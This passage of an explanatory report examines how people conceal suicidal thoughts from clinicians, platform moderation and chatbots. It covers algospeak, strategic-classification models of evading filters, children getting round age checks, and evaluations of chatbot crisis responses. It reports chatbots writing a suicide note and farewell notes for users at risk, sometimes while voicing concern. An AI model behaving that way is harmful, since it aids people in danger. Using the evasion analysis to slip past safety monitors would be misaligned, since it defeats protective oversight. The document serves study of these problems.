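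In *Retraction Note*, Just, Pan and colleagues (2023) withdrew their paper, which used AI to identify suicide risk from brain scans. Retraction Watch's *High-profile paper that used AI to identify suicide risk from brain scans* (2023) quotes their explanation that they had overestimated the accuracy by tuning the features to that dataset. According to Just, the main effect was still reliable and a corrected paper was on its way. The reported 91% accuracy is no longer evidence that brain scans show signs of suicidal thinking, though the retraction doesn't rule out that they do.

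The method would have depended on the patient anyway. An expert quoted by the Science Media Centre pointed out that this kind of scanning needs cooperative patients, who must lie still and think about the words they are shown. The researchers also relied on participants' own accounts to decide who was suicidal, so anyone who hid suicidal thoughts could have ended up in the comparison group.

### Speech, phones and social media

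Programs that analyse speech may still rely on someone asking about suicide directly. *Detection of Suicidal Ideation in Clinical Interviews for Depression* reports AUCs between 0.76 and 0.92 for a program that analysed people's answers when an interviewer asked about suicide. The rating for that same question also determined who counted as suicidal. The program might save a clinician time, but the study doesn't show that it could detect suicidal thoughts in someone who denied having them.

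A phone can record movement and location, and a watch can record sleep and heart rate, without asking the person anything. Researchers call this passive sensing. These measurements could pick up some signs of the suicide crisis syndrome, such as insomnia. Galynker and colleagues cite a study of high-risk Norwegian inpatients in which insomnia and disturbed emotions were associated with suicide over the next three years. They also suggest that overarousal may reduce the natural variation in the time between heartbeats, but describe this link as hypothetical. Bad sleep has many other causes, so an alarm based on sleep alone would usually be false.

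To learn which patterns are dangerous, a program also needs data on when people were suicidal. Researchers often get this from ratings that participants enter in an app. If someone rates their suicidal thoughts as zero on a night when they were suicidal, the program learns to treat that night's data as safe. Participants also have to install the app, grant it access to their data, and keep the phone or watch charged and with them. They can stop at any time.

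Scanning social media posts requires no special equipment, and Galynker told Psychiatric Times that people now reveal suicidal thoughts on Reddit and Instagram. Scanning could find someone who hides these thoughts from a doctor but shares them with strangers, though not someone who posts nothing about them.

### Tests on people who said no

Most of these methods are trained on data from people whose risk became known, so verification bias can make the methods seem more accurate than they are. The severity of this bias depends on what researchers count as a true case.

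Rus Prelog, Rojnic Kuzman and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect, machine learning-based suicide risk screening*, built a questionnaire that covers habits, satisfaction with life and ways of coping with stress but never mentions suicide. They trained a model on 2,989 Slovenians, tested it on 2,364 Croatians and got an AUC of 0.80. They recommend the method partly because many people won't answer direct questions truthfully, but they identified the suicidal participants by asking them directly. If a Croatian participant hid suicidal thoughts and the model correctly flagged that person, the researchers would have counted it as a false alarm. The result therefore shows how well the questionnaire finds people willing to admit to suicidal thoughts.

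Models trained on suicide deaths and hospital-treated self-harm avoid much of this problem, because someone who denied suicidal thoughts and then died by suicide still counts as a case. The pooled figures from Spittal and colleagues are based on these outcomes, but they don't show whether the models work equally well for people who denied suicidal thoughts and people who acknowledged them. They also exclude self-harm that never reached a hospital.

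Bernecker and colleagues studied the right group, soldiers who denied suicidal ideation, but *A comparison of self-reported risk and protective factors* (Brent, Grupp-Phelan and colleagues, 2023) tests the implicit method more directly. In that study, 1,679 adolescents in 13 American emergency departments took the implicit test and a long questionnaire, and were asked three months later about suicide attempts. Eighty-five had made one. The implicit test had an AUC of only 0.59 overall, but 0.67 among adolescents who had said they had no suicidal thoughts in the past week. Among those who reported such thoughts, its results had no clear relationship with later attempts.

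A test that works best on people who say no would be very useful, but the true value behind the 0.67 estimate could plausibly be as low as 0.55. Brent and colleagues also cite a German study of adult inpatients that found neither this pattern nor any ability to predict attempts.

Ordinary questions did far better. Among the adolescents who reported no recent suicidal thoughts, answers about past suicidal behaviour, distressing events and connection to other people gave an AUC of 0.90. Adding the implicit test raised it only to 0.91. Of these adolescents, 19% disclosed an earlier suicide attempt, and 14% disclosed suicidal thoughts or thoughts of self-harm on another form that covered two weeks instead of one. Another 123 participants chose "no response" when asked about the past week, a choice that earlier research had linked to a higher risk than answering "no".

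This result is encouraging for people who deny suicidal thoughts but will talk about the rest of their lives, but it is less informative about people who hide everything. The follow-up also relied on participants' own reports, so an adolescent who concealed an attempt at both interviews would have counted as safe, making the questionnaire look more accurate than it was.

### Who agrees to take part

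Brent and colleagues approached 10,664 adolescents, all with a parent or guardian, and 62% agreed to join. Of the 2,897 they selected for follow-up, 58% produced a valid implicit test and stayed in contact for three months. Those who did were more likely to be white and to have better-educated parents, and they had a history of more severe suicidal thoughts. The team also discarded 90 tests because of very fast responses or too many errors.

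Refusals alone can greatly reduce the number of cases a test finds. If 38% of patients refused a test with a sensitivity of 50%, and were at the same risk as those who accepted, the test would find only 31% of the true cases. If people who were hiding something refused more often, it would find even fewer.

A hospital can score existing records without losing people in this way, but patients who know about the scoring may change what they tell their doctors. Knorr and Ammerman's participants understated their suicidal thoughts because they didn't want a phone call or a welfare check, and a high risk score could lead to either. A patient might stop mentioning insomnia or skip an appointment, and the record would then show less risk.

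The same worry applies to implicit tests and brain scans. Volunteers in a research study have little to lose by trying their best, while a patient whose score could lead to hospital admission has a reason to refuse or to make little effort. Even if a hospital made the test compulsory, the patient could still choose not to concentrate.

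## What do users do when they learn what moderation looks for?

Patients who know that a hospital scores their records may change what they tell their doctors, but this is hard to observe. Such changes are easier to observe on social networks, because people post in public and researchers can study what they post after a rule changes.

The best-measured case began in February 2012, when a Huffington Post writer published an exposé of blogs that promoted eating disorders. By May, Instagram, Pinterest and Tumblr had announced plans to reduce such content. Members of pro-eating-disorder communities treat eating disorders as a way of life instead of an illness, and they find one another's posts through hashtags. Instagram blocked searches for some of these hashtags and put a warning in front of others.

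When Instagram restricted tags used by pro-eating disorder communities, members misspelled them, and the misspellings grew more complex over time. Stevie Chancellor and colleagues (2016) reported this in *Instagram Content Moderation and Lexical Variation in Pro-Eating Disorder Communities*, a study of 2.5 million posts from 2011 to 2014. Participation and support for eating disorders were 15% to 30% higher in the communities that used the misspelled tags. According to Georgia Tech's *Banning Words on Instagram Doesn’t Help* (2016), posts with these tags also discussed self-harm, isolation and thoughts of suicide more often than posts in the larger community.

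*#anorexia, #anarexia, #anarexyia* (Stewart, Chancellor and colleagues, 2017) found that members' spellings kept drifting further from the originals across more than two million posts, although small changes would have been enough to get past the restrictions. Newcomers drove the change by adopting the most extreme versions, and those who did so tended to stay longer. Posts with more heavily altered spellings also got more likes. An odd spelling had become a sign of belonging, so some people who used it may not have been thinking about moderation.

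Georgia Tech claimed in its headline that banning words makes things worse, but the study can't show this because it had no similar community without restrictions for comparison. People who learn a new spelling are probably the most committed members, who might have posted more, and about darker subjects, anyway. The data also leave out people who searched for a blocked tag, found nothing and gave up. If half of the audience had left and the rest had become 30% more active, total activity would still have fallen by 35%. The restrictions clearly failed to stop the most determined members, but they may have kept some casual visitors away.

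Chancellor's team proposed leaving the tags searchable, but showing links to sources of help and suggesting recovery-related search terms. Members would then have less reason to disguise their tags, though the study didn't test whether this would work.

### What a coded word reveals

TikTok users commonly change or replace words so that moderation software won't recognise them, a practice usually called algospeak. *Algospeak, Hiding in the Open* (2026) notes that journalists drew attention to the practice before researchers did, and that an early academic study collected 70 examples from creators. For that study, Ella Steen and colleagues (2023) interviewed 19 people who made TikTok videos. *Language, Place, and Social Media* (2026) summarises the creators' methods, which include replacing letters with numbers, symbols and emojis, and using sound-alikes such as "leg booty" for LGBT.

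These creators were mostly trying to avoid moderation they considered unjustified, including of videos about gay and lesbian life, while making sure their audience could still find them. People who talk about suicide have similar reasons. The press has widely reported that users write "unalive" because they expect a post containing "suicide" or "kill" to disappear or reach fewer people. A bereaved sister, someone describing their recovery, a true-crime presenter, a student joking about homework and a person who intends to die might all use the word. A reader can infer from it that the writer was thinking about moderation, or has picked up the habits of people who do, but can infer little about the writer's intentions.

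*When Youth Enter the Algorithmic Wild* (2026) examined 1,755 potentially harmful videos from the recommendation feeds of teenagers on the Chinese platforms Douyin and Kwai. At least 11.05% had coded terms in their titles, captions, on-screen text or speech. The share may be higher, because the annotators could count only the codes they recognised.

To use coded terms as a warning sign, a moderator would also need to know how often they appear in harmless videos. If 1% of all videos were harmful, and coded terms appeared in 11% of harmful videos and 2% of harmless ones, only about 5% of the videos with coded terms would be harmful. That might justify reviewing a video more closely, but not removing it.

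Many people who post harmful content don't need to disguise it. *Malicious earworms and useful memes* (2025), a study of how the far right uses popular sounds on TikTok, found that few hateful videos disappeared, even when the hate was explicit in the audio or text. It suggests that part of the reason may be TikTok's reliance on user reports. If viewers are mainly sympathetic, few of them will report what they see.

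*Zeitgeist-Aware Multimodal (ZAM) Datasets of Pro-Eating Disorder Short-Form Videos* (2026) describes a cycle in which users respond to each word ban with new terms, and also start to communicate through images and sounds that a text filter can't detect. The images and sounds associated with pro-eating disorder content change quickly, so a classifier trained on videos from before the early 2020s would have had few examples of some imagery that later became common.

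Users who disguise a message to get past moderation can only alter it so much, because their audience still has to understand it. *Algospeak, Hiding in the Open* treats this as a trade-off and proposes a way to measure how far someone can alter a message before readers lose its meaning. A creator who wants a million viewers needs a code that most of them know, and moderators can learn it too. A small group that has agreed on its terms in private can alter its messages much more.

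### What a disguise is worth

Computer scientists model this contest as a game. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) applies the idea to spam filters. The paper assumes that a spammer knows how the filter works, looks for the changes that would get a message past it with the least effort, and makes them if delivery is worth the effort. The designer anticipates this and builds the filter that will work best on the altered messages.

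Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015), in *Strategic Classification*, set out a more general version with two players, the Jury and the Contestant. The Jury publishes a classifier f. The Contestant has true features x, but can show different features y at a cost of c(x, y), and chooses y to maximise:

f(y) − c(x, y)

Here f(y) is the value of the classifier's decision to the Contestant. The Jury sees only y, but it wants its decisions to match what each Contestant deserves based on x.

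In an invented example, a platform scores posts from 0 to 1 and removes those scoring 0.7 or more. For simplicity, a post is harmful if it scores at least 0.7 before any disguise, and harmless otherwise. Authors gain 1 when a post gets through but lose 0.5 in effort and clarity for each 0.1 that disguise takes off its score, so they disguise a post only if it needs a reduction of less than 0.2. Someone whose post scores 0.8 needs to take off just over 0.1, which leaves a net gain of about 0.5. Harmful posts scoring below 0.9 therefore get through, while those scoring higher aren't worth disguising.

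The platform could respond by lowering the threshold to 0.5. The author of a 0.8 post would then have to lower its score by 0.3 to get it through, at a cost of 1.5, and so would give up. The platform would again catch everything above 0.7, but anyone who writes a harmless post scoring between 0.5 and 0.7 would now have to alter it or lose it.

The table is based on an assumed 100 harmful posts between 0.7 and 0.9, another 50 above 0.9, and 800 harmless posts spread evenly between 0.5 and 0.7.

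| Threshold and response | Harmful posts removed, of 150 | Harmless posts altered, of 800 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7, nobody disguises | 150 | 0 |
| 0.7, authors disguise when it pays | 50 | 0 |
| 0.5, authors disguise when it pays | 150 | 800 |

With the lower threshold, the 800 harmless authors each spend 0.5 units of effort on average, or 400 in total. Milli, Dragan and colleagues call this kind of effort the social burden in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (2018). They prove that any gain for the institution from a stricter rule comes with a rise in the social burden, and show that the burden can fall hardest on disadvantaged groups. Suppose in the example that disguise takes twice as much effort for a quarter of the harmless authors, perhaps because they are writing in a second language or don't know the current codes. They can take only 0.1 off their scores, so the half of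 them whose posts score above 0.6 lose those posts, 100 in all.

The lower threshold also changes what a disguise indicates about a post. Every disguised post was harmful when the threshold was 0.7, but at 0.5 they are all harmless, because people with harmful posts have given up. Real platforms fall somewhere in between, but the more strictly a platform moderates a subject, the more coded language will come from people whose posts are harmless.

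### Where real platforms differ

Inventing a code and teaching it to an audience takes effort, but copying one takes almost none. If the effort needed for each 0.1 of disguise fell from 0.5 to 0.1, an author could justify taking a full point off the score, and no threshold would catch anything. The newcomers in Stewart's study could copy existing spellings, and they took up the most altered ones as they joined. A platform can make disguise harder again by learning the code, so both sides have to keep adapting.

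No real classifier is as accurate as the one in the example. Even at 0.7, a real one would remove some harmless posts and miss some harmful ones that nobody had disguised. The example also leaves out other choices users have. They may stop posting harmful material, move to another platform or, like some banned users of AI services, come back with a new account. The designer sees only that the posts have gone and can't tell which of these choices users made.

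Finding the best rule is also hard. Hardt's team shows that when the difficulty of disguise has no convenient structure, even getting close to the best rule is NP-hard, meaning that no known method stays fast as the number of cases grows, even if the designer knows the right answer for every person. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) adds that finding even a rule that no small adjustment would improve can be infeasible, unless a widely held assumption about computation is wrong. These are worst-case results, and a platform can often find a decent rule by trial and error, though each trial gives users a chance to learn what it looks for.

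### Children who give a false age

Asking users for their date of birth is a simple form of monitoring, which they can evade by giving a false one. Research for Ofcom, the British communications regulator, found in 2022 that about a third of children aged 8 to 17 with a social media profile had an account age of 18 or over. The figure was 22% in August 2024, according to Biometric Update. The later number comes from Ofcom's newer series of surveys, so the fall may partly reflect a change of method. For BBC News' *'It's so easy to lie'*, journalists opened accounts with adult ages on several major platforms, none of which asked for proof.

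Some of these children did not set out to pass as adults. A ten-year-old who claims to be 13 to join will have an account age of 18 at 15, without lying again. In the 2022 research, 60% of the 8- to 12-year-olds who used these platforms had their own profile, although most platforms set a minimum age of 13. Up to two thirds of those with profiles had help from a parent or guardian to set one up.

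Since July 2025, British law has required some services to use stronger age checks, such as estimating age from a face photo or matching the user to an identity document. Ofcom's *Report on the use of age assurance* (2026) counts more than 69 million completed checks on 32 services in the second half of 2025, 23 times as many as in the previous six months. A virtual private network (VPN) can make a user appear to be in another country. Only 5% of children said they had used one to reach content or features meant for older people, though some may not have wanted to admit it.

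It was easier for children to visit sites without age checks than to defeat the checks. All of the ten most popular pornography sites in Britain now check ages, but 47% of the pornography sites that children visited did not. Ofcom concludes that age checks work on individual services when operators set them up properly, but don't yet work across the whole system because users move to other services. On social media, 73% of 11- to 17-year-olds recalled seeing harmful content in the four weeks before a survey in late 2025, compared with 70% before the duties took effect. Weak moderation or recommendation systems could also explain that result, since a platform that checks a user's age still has to find harmful posts and keep them out of the feed.

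### Australia's under-16 rule

Australia went further in December 2025 by requiring ten platforms to take reasonable steps to stop children under 16 from having accounts. The platforms removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts by mid-December, according to *Social Media Minimum Age* (2026), a compliance report by eSafety, the Australian online safety regulator. But some of those accounts were inactive, and one child can have several. In a later evaluation, eSafety found that the share of under-16s with an account had fallen from 52.4% to 42.1% after three months, while the share using the platforms, with or without an account, had fallen only from 85.9% to 81.5%. The follow-up sample was 803 children aged 10 to 15, according to EconoTimes' *eSafety Survey Finds Lower Share of Children With Restricted Accounts* (2026).

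Barnes, Hall and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing early effects of Australia's Social Media Minimum Age Act*, surveyed 436 adolescents just before the rule began and 408 of them again about three months later. More than 85% of those under 16 were still using the restricted platforms, mostly through their own accounts. Depending on the age group, 15% to 19% had gained access with a fake account, 9% to 29% with someone else's account, and 6% to 11% with a private browser. Only 2% to 3% had used a VPN or similar service. The age check they encountered most often was a request to state their age.

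Many children kept their accounts without having to evade an age check. When eSafety surveyed 898 parents in early 2026, 66.8% of those whose child still had an account said the platform had not yet asked the child to verify their age. The young Australians who hadn't told a therapist about suicidal thoughts because the therapist never asked were in a similar position. In both cases, someone who looked only at the outcome would overestimate how much people were hiding.

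Some platforms did ask for a check, but let children repeat it until they passed. Suppose a face check wrongly passes a 15-year-old one time in five, and each attempt is independent. Then 67% of 15-year-olds would pass within five attempts. Real attempts are unlikely to be fully independent, since the same face tends to produce similar estimates, but a different camera angle or lighting could change the result.

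Barnes's team also tried to measure the effect of the law itself by comparing adolescents just under 16 with those just over. If the law had reduced daily use, use should have jumped at the 16th birthday. They found no clear jump, but only 87 participants were close enough to the cut-off for the main analysis, and the confidence interval ran from a fall of 92 percentage points to a rise of 83, which rules out almost nothing. In a simple before-and-after comparison, daily social media use fell from 78% to 69% among 14- and 15-year-olds and rose from 80% to 89% among those aged 16 and over.

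The eSafety evaluation found that some groups of parents had become less aware of their children's social media use, particularly parents of girls and of children aged 10 to 12. Children who once used these platforms openly may now be hiding it at home, or parents who believe the ban is working may have stopped checking.

### Should platforms keep their rules secret?

In the basic model the Jury publishes its rule, but platforms seldom reveal their thresholds. *Bayesian Strategic Classification* (2024) studies users who don't know the rule and have only beliefs about it. In the earlier example, suppose the threshold is 0.7 but authors think it is equally likely to be 0.5 or 0.7. Someone with a harmful post scoring 0.85 would have to spend 0.75 to get it just below 0.7, for a half chance of gaining 1. The expected gain is only 0.5, so the author doesn't try. Secrecy therefore stops harmful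 posts scoring between 0.8 and 0.9, which would have got through if their authors had known the rule.

Hiding the rule also affects people who write harmless posts. The author of one that scores 0.55 thinks it has a 50% chance of being removed, and will accept a loss of 0.25 to bring the score below 0.5, even though the post would have stayed up unchanged. Some algospeak is probably unnecessary too, because users who can't see the rule guess that it is stricter than it is.

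The people a secret rule is meant to stop also learn it fastest. Every post that is removed or left up reveals something about the rule, and members of an active community can pool what they learn. Someone who posts once about a brother's suicide has no such experience. According to *Bayesian Strategic Classification*, the designer can sometimes do better by releasing true but incomplete information, because people with acceptable posts then know enough to get them through. Working out exactly how much to release is again NP-hard in general.

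Fairness matters too, because people can't contest a decision if they don't know what they did wrong. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires platforms to tell users why their posts were removed, and requires larger platforms to handle complaints. A platform can meet much of this need without publishing its word lists or scores, by stating what it forbids, such as encouraging eating disorders, and telling users which rule their post broke. Users then know what to contest, while anyone trying to evade the rules still has to guess how the software detects violations. This works best if a person reviews the appeal, because a classifier that misclassified a post about recovering from an eating disorder would probably do so again.

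Appeals are also one of the few ways a platform can find out how many harmless users it has wrongly stopped. Ofcom's evidence on age checks suggests that many services aren't collecting this information. Only six services gave Ofcom any data on how many appeals had succeeded. Fifteen described customer support or manual review, while others offered a different type of check or only another attempt at the same one. Unlimited attempts are a poor substitute for an appeal, since they give a wrongly rejected adult and a 15-year-old the same extra chances. A reviewer who examines an identity document can let the adult in without also admitting the child, but the adult must hand over the document.

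## Do chatbots notice distress or intent that users disguise?

People who disguise a post on a social network still need other people to understand it. Chatbot users likewise need the model to understand what they are asking for, but their purpose is much easier to hide, since most requests make sense without a stated reason.

### Safeguards that read the same words

AI companies rely first on how they train a model to respond. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) explains that the company writes detailed guides to the features of sensitive conversations and to good and bad responses, and uses them to teach ChatGPT. A model that recognises distress needs no separate alarm to ask about it, suggest a helpline or decline part of a request.

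Axios' *Study*, a news report on chatbots and suicide risk, says Anthropic uses classifiers alongside its model to recognise signs of crisis and show users where to find support. Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025) reports that OpenAI said in September 2025 it was starting to send some conversations with signs of acute distress to its reasoning models, which it believed followed safety guidelines more consistently.

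In the last step, human reviewers can read a flagged conversation and decide whether to escalate it. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that has to search through millions of ChatGPT messages and can't keep up.

Several safeguards together help less than they seem to, because they all rely on the same text. If a model and a classifier each missed 30% of disguised cases, 9% would get past both if their misses were unrelated, but 30% would if they missed the same cases. Disguise makes shared misses more likely, because a message that seems ordinary will often get past both. Reviewers who read only flagged conversations won't see the cases that both miss.

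### What OpenAI's figures count

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. If ChatGPT has 900 million weekly users, that is about 1.35 million people a week, according to NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026).

OpenAI also estimated that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit indicators of suicidal ideation or intent. Comparing this figure with the 0.15% doesn't show how many users give only indirect signs, because it counts messages instead of people and covers ideation as well as planning.

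Neither figure is an estimate of how many ChatGPT users are suicidal. Someone who has a plan but asks only for help with a cover letter gives no explicit indicators and would be missing from the 0.15% even if OpenAI's measurements were perfect. Multiplying the weekly figure by 52 wouldn't give a yearly one, because some people will have such conversations in more than one week.

OpenAI's measurements are imperfect, and small errors matter because the share it reports, 0.15%, is so low. If its system finds every user with explicit indicators but also wrongly counts one in 1,000 of the others, the true share is only about 0.05%. If it raises no false alarms but finds only half of the true cases, the true share is 0.3%. OpenAI warns that its estimates may change materially as its methods improve.

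The same problem affects OpenAI's reports of progress. The company estimated that new safeguards and an update to GPT-5, then ChatGPT's default model, had cut the rate of inadequate responses about suicide and self-harm by 65%. To measure this in real use, OpenAI first has to find the relevant conversations, so it does not count responses in conversations where nothing looks like distress.

OpenAI also tests its models on conversations it selects because they are likely to produce bad responses, so the results don't describe everyday use. On more than 1,000 of these about self-harm and suicide, 91% of the updated model's responses were scored automatically as meeting the company's standards, up from 77%. Clinicians who rated responses for OpenAI agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time, so some apparent failures may be matters of opinion.

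These numbers are also part of the reason human reviewers fall behind. If each reviewer could read 500 conversations a week, it would take 2,700 reviewers to read one conversation from each of the 1.35 million people in a week. A company can reduce the load by sending reviewers only the highest-scoring conversations, but those will mostly be the ones in which people spoke plainly.

### What Transluce found

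The largest independent test of how chatbots respond to people in crisis comes from Transluce, a San Francisco nonprofit that studies AI behaviour. In August 2026, it published results for 77 model variants from eight developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The variants dated from May 2024 to July 2026.

Transluce created 157 simulated users with suicidal ideation, psychosis or mania, and ran more than 50,000 conversations between them and the models. Automated judges scored each conversation for 14 behaviours, which Transluce had defined with more than 30 clinical experts. Half of these behaviours have a well-understood effect on people in crisis, while the rest, such as helping with creative writing about suicide, are less clear-cut.

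OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the companies being tested, helped make the simulated users more realistic. They scanned their users' chats over a set period and sent Transluce anonymised patterns, but not the conversations. Transluce has published a template of its agreements with the companies and an account of how the arrangement might affect its independence.

Newer models almost never endorsed or facilitated suicide, and they were better at connecting users with human support. The newest models also reinforced delusions and mania much less, in about 2% to 36% of conversations depending on the model, compared with 69% to 82% for GPT-4o, Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5. Transluce could test these older models only through the developer interface because the companies had removed them from their consumer apps, where the models may have behaved differently.

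Even a very rare failure can affect many people at this scale. The average variant took part in about 650 conversations, and a model with no failures in 650 independent conversations could still plausibly have a true failure rate of almost 0.5%. Among 1.35 million people a week, that rate would affect more than 6,000 people weekly. Many of the simulated users were deliberately difficult, so the rate in ordinary use might be much lower, but a test of this size can't show that it is close to zero.

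Most of the remaining problems arose when a model treated the user's situation as a practical task. Transluce found that recent models were still willing to help with creative writing about suicide when details suggested that it might be about the user. The few remaining cases where models helped someone prepare for death were often similar. For example, models helped with farewell notes to loved ones.

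Transluce's chief scientist, Sarah Schwettmann, told Axios that models aren't very good at detecting distress in these requests. That may only partly explain why they provide harmful material, because many responses expressed concern and still helped. A model might urge the user to seek support and then write what the user had asked for. This is an improvement over older models, which were more likely to provide the material without expressing any concern, but the user still gets it.

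A chatbot may give a helpline number simply because the user mentioned suicide, even if it hasn't recognised the user's distress. A novelist and a person in danger would then both receive the number. To check whether the chatbot recognises distress, a tester would have to compare its responses to the same request with and without the worrying details.

Transluce also compared the consumer apps with the versions that developers use. Apart from banners showing where to get help, the apps were generally no safer than the developer versions. Any other safeguards in the apps therefore seem to make little difference to what the models write, so most of the protection in the responses must come from training. Those safeguards may still do things that a transcript doesn't show, such as passing the conversation to a reviewer.

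### Do the simulated users hide anything?

Operators rarely learn which real people their monitors have missed. Researchers who simulate users know what state each one is in, so they can count every miss, including those in which the user was hiding something.

The researchers also have to decide how a simulated user hides distress. Many of Transluce's simulated users were difficult edge cases, and in some conversations the risk showed only in details of a writing task. These users disguised their distress but still left clues, because without any clues a model could only guess. Tests like this can measure how well models pick up clues, but not how many real users leave them.

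Simulated users modeled on real chats may still underrepresent people who disguise their distress well. To learn how people talk about mental health, a company first has to identify the conversations about it, presumably with software that finds the obvious ones most easily.

*A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026), published in Nature Medicine, presents SIM-VAIL, an evaluation that varies the user's condition separately from what the user wants from the conversation. Its 30 simulated users combine five vulnerabilities, such as depression, mania and insecure attachment, with six conversational intents. The researchers tested nine chatbots in 810 conversations and scored the responses for 13 kinds of risk, according to Becker's Behavioral Health's *New audit framework finds AI chatbots reinforce mental health risk patterns*. The chatbots showed concerning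 behaviour most often with simulated users who had psychosis or mania, and least often with those who had obsessive-compulsive disorder.

This design could be useful for studying disguise because it lets researchers change the user while keeping the purpose of the conversation the same. But the conversations lasted at most ten turns. Risk in the SIM-VAIL conversations tended to build up over several turns, and a real user may reveal distress over weeks. Each combination of user and chatbot also had only about three conversations, too few to say much about any one combination.

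SIM-VAIL scores how risky a chatbot's responses are, not whether the chatbot recognised the user's condition. A chatbot that was careful with everyone could score well without detecting anything. That might be good for users, but calling it detection would be misleading.

Leading AI labs pay the company Mpathic for advice on high-risk conversations. For its mPACT benchmark, clinicians write scenarios that include both explicit and subtle expressions of risk, and trained psychologists then play the users in long conversations with the chatbots. The chatbots had the most trouble with the subtle expressions, according to Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026). Mpathic has a commercial interest in finding such problems, but Transluce's results support the same conclusion.

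Psychologists can probably imitate a guarded patient better than software can, but the patients they know best are those who eventually opened up. Researchers could also test models on real conversations donated by users, but the donors would be people who had since realised that something was wrong and were willing to share it. People who are still hiding their distress are therefore the hardest to represent in any test.

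All of these tests concern users in psychological difficulty. A person who wants help with an attack or a fraud has more reason to remove every clue, and no reason to hope that the chatbot will notice. Chatbots are therefore likely to be worse at spotting disguised plans to harm others than these results suggest.

### The same request from different people

A plausible pretext can weaken a safeguard because novelists, researchers and people at risk may all send the same request. If the messages are identical and the model has no other information about the senders, it has no basis for treating them differently.

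Suppose 10,000 people ask a chatbot for a story in which a character says goodbye to their family, and 100 of them are thinking about their own death. If the chatbot refuses everyone, it turns away those 100 people and 9,900 others who have ordinary reasons for asking. If it refuses half of the requests at random, it turns away about 50 people at risk and 4,950 others. In both cases, about 1% of the people it refuses are at risk, the same share as in the whole group.

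If a user mentioned something earlier that is ten times as common among people at risk as among others, the chance that this user is at risk rises from 1% to about 9%. A second, independent clue of the same strength raises it to about 50%. Transluce's criticism concerns cases like these, where the context should have raised suspicion even if the request alone would not.

Schwettmann came across a real example while working on the evaluation. Axios reports that a friend showed her a story Claude had been writing about the friend's own suicide, and that it included a prediction of how Schwettmann might react. Naming a real friend is a much stronger clue than the story's subject, though some novelists put their friends in their books.

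How a chatbot should respond to a 9% risk depends on how much harm a mistake would do. If every such case led to a police visit, ten of every 11 visits would be to people who were not at risk. Asking whether the story is about the user does almost no harm, but the chatbot, like a nurse, relies on the person to answer honestly.

A denial still lowers the probability that a user is at risk. Suppose that half of the people at risk deny it, roughly the rate in Obegi's review of clinical interviews, and that everyone else truthfully says no. After a denial, the estimate would fall from 9% to about 5%, or from 50% to about 34%. A model should therefore take a denial into account, since the writer may be honest, but it shouldn't drop the subject after only one.

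Refusing to help isn't always safe. Some people may find it easier to write about suicidal thoughts through a character than to state them directly. If the chatbot refuses and ends the discussion, it loses the chance to find out more, and the user can still write the story alone or with another model. Some requests are so dangerous to answer that the user's purpose hardly matters, but a request for a sad story is seldom one of them.

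### A woman who told only the chatbot

Some people who hide suicidal thoughts from everyone they know reveal them to a chatbot. Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old American who had worked in public health policy, moved in with her parents in the autumn of 2024 when her mental health began to decline. She told them about her anxiety and poor sleep, and by late November she was using the word "depression". Her father, a psychologist who studies depression, helped her find a therapist. She died by suicide in early February 2025.

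According to NPR, Rottenberg had not told her parents or her best friend how bad things were, and her therapist had no idea that she was suicidal. Her parents had noticed her anxiety and sleeplessness, two of the signs common in the records of Berman's patients, but thought these were natural in someone looking for a job.

In RNZ's *'The AI chatbot helped her write a suicide note'*, the journalist Laura Reiley recalls that the best friend of her daughter, Rottenberg, found Rottenberg's ChatGPT conversations on her laptop about six months after her death. The log came to nearly 1,800 pages. Rottenberg had mostly used ChatGPT for everyday tasks like finding recipes and editing job applications, but she had also instructed it to act as a therapist called Harry. She told it that she was having suicidal thoughts and that they were making it harder to recover.

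She had not disguised anything, and ChatGPT addressed the thoughts directly. It encouraged her to seek professional help, make a safety plan and contact a crisis line, though NPR could not establish whether she called. It first refused to write her a suicide note, but later wrote the one she left for her parents.

Rottenberg revealed the danger she was in to the chatbot but hid it from her therapist, so her case would have been open to a monitor that read her chats. The chatbot responded, but nobody who could intervene ever learned of the danger. The psychologist Ursula Whiteside, who read the log for NPR, said that the chatbot responded to what Rottenberg asked for and not necessarily to her state of mind. A therapist who knew she was suicidal would have talked about those thoughts first. Whiteside also thought the chatbot should have explored why Rottenberg didn't want to tell her therapist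 or anyone else.

In an essay that Futurism's *Matter of Life and Death* quotes, Reiley wrote that her daughter may have been afraid of what could follow if she told her therapist, and that talking to a robot "had fewer consequences". She also told NPR that her daughter was deeply ashamed of falling apart after being so successful. Fear and shame are common reasons for hiding suicidal thoughts from clinicians, but here they are a mother's interpretation.

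Reiley believes that without the chatbot, other people would have seen more of her daughter's distress and her daughter might still be alive, though nobody can know. Many people hid suicidal thoughts from professionals long before chatbots existed. But a chatbot could make those thoughts easier to hide by letting someone talk about them without anyone else finding out.

OpenAI told NPR that ChatGPT is now trained to recognise indirect cues and warning signs that emerge over time, and since May 2026 users have been able to nominate a trusted contact for it to alert. *ChatGPT for Teens has special safeguards* (Chatterjee, 2026) reports that the watchdog group Common Sense Media tested a version that OpenAI launched in August 2026. Most of its safeguards failed, and it did not alert parents when users talked about self-harm and suicide. The software may have failed to detect the danger, or it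 may have detected the danger but not sent an alert.

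## Do bans, reports and alerts lead users to hide more?

An alert to a parent may save one teenager but lead others to write less openly. Soldiers and pilots hide symptoms when an honest answer could end their careers, and chatbot users have similar reasons to hide things when a conversation can lead to a ban, a message to a relative or a visit from the police.

### The Tumbler Ridge accounts

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and then died by suicide. Six of the victims were at the local secondary school. OpenAI had banned the attacker's ChatGPT account more than seven months earlier.

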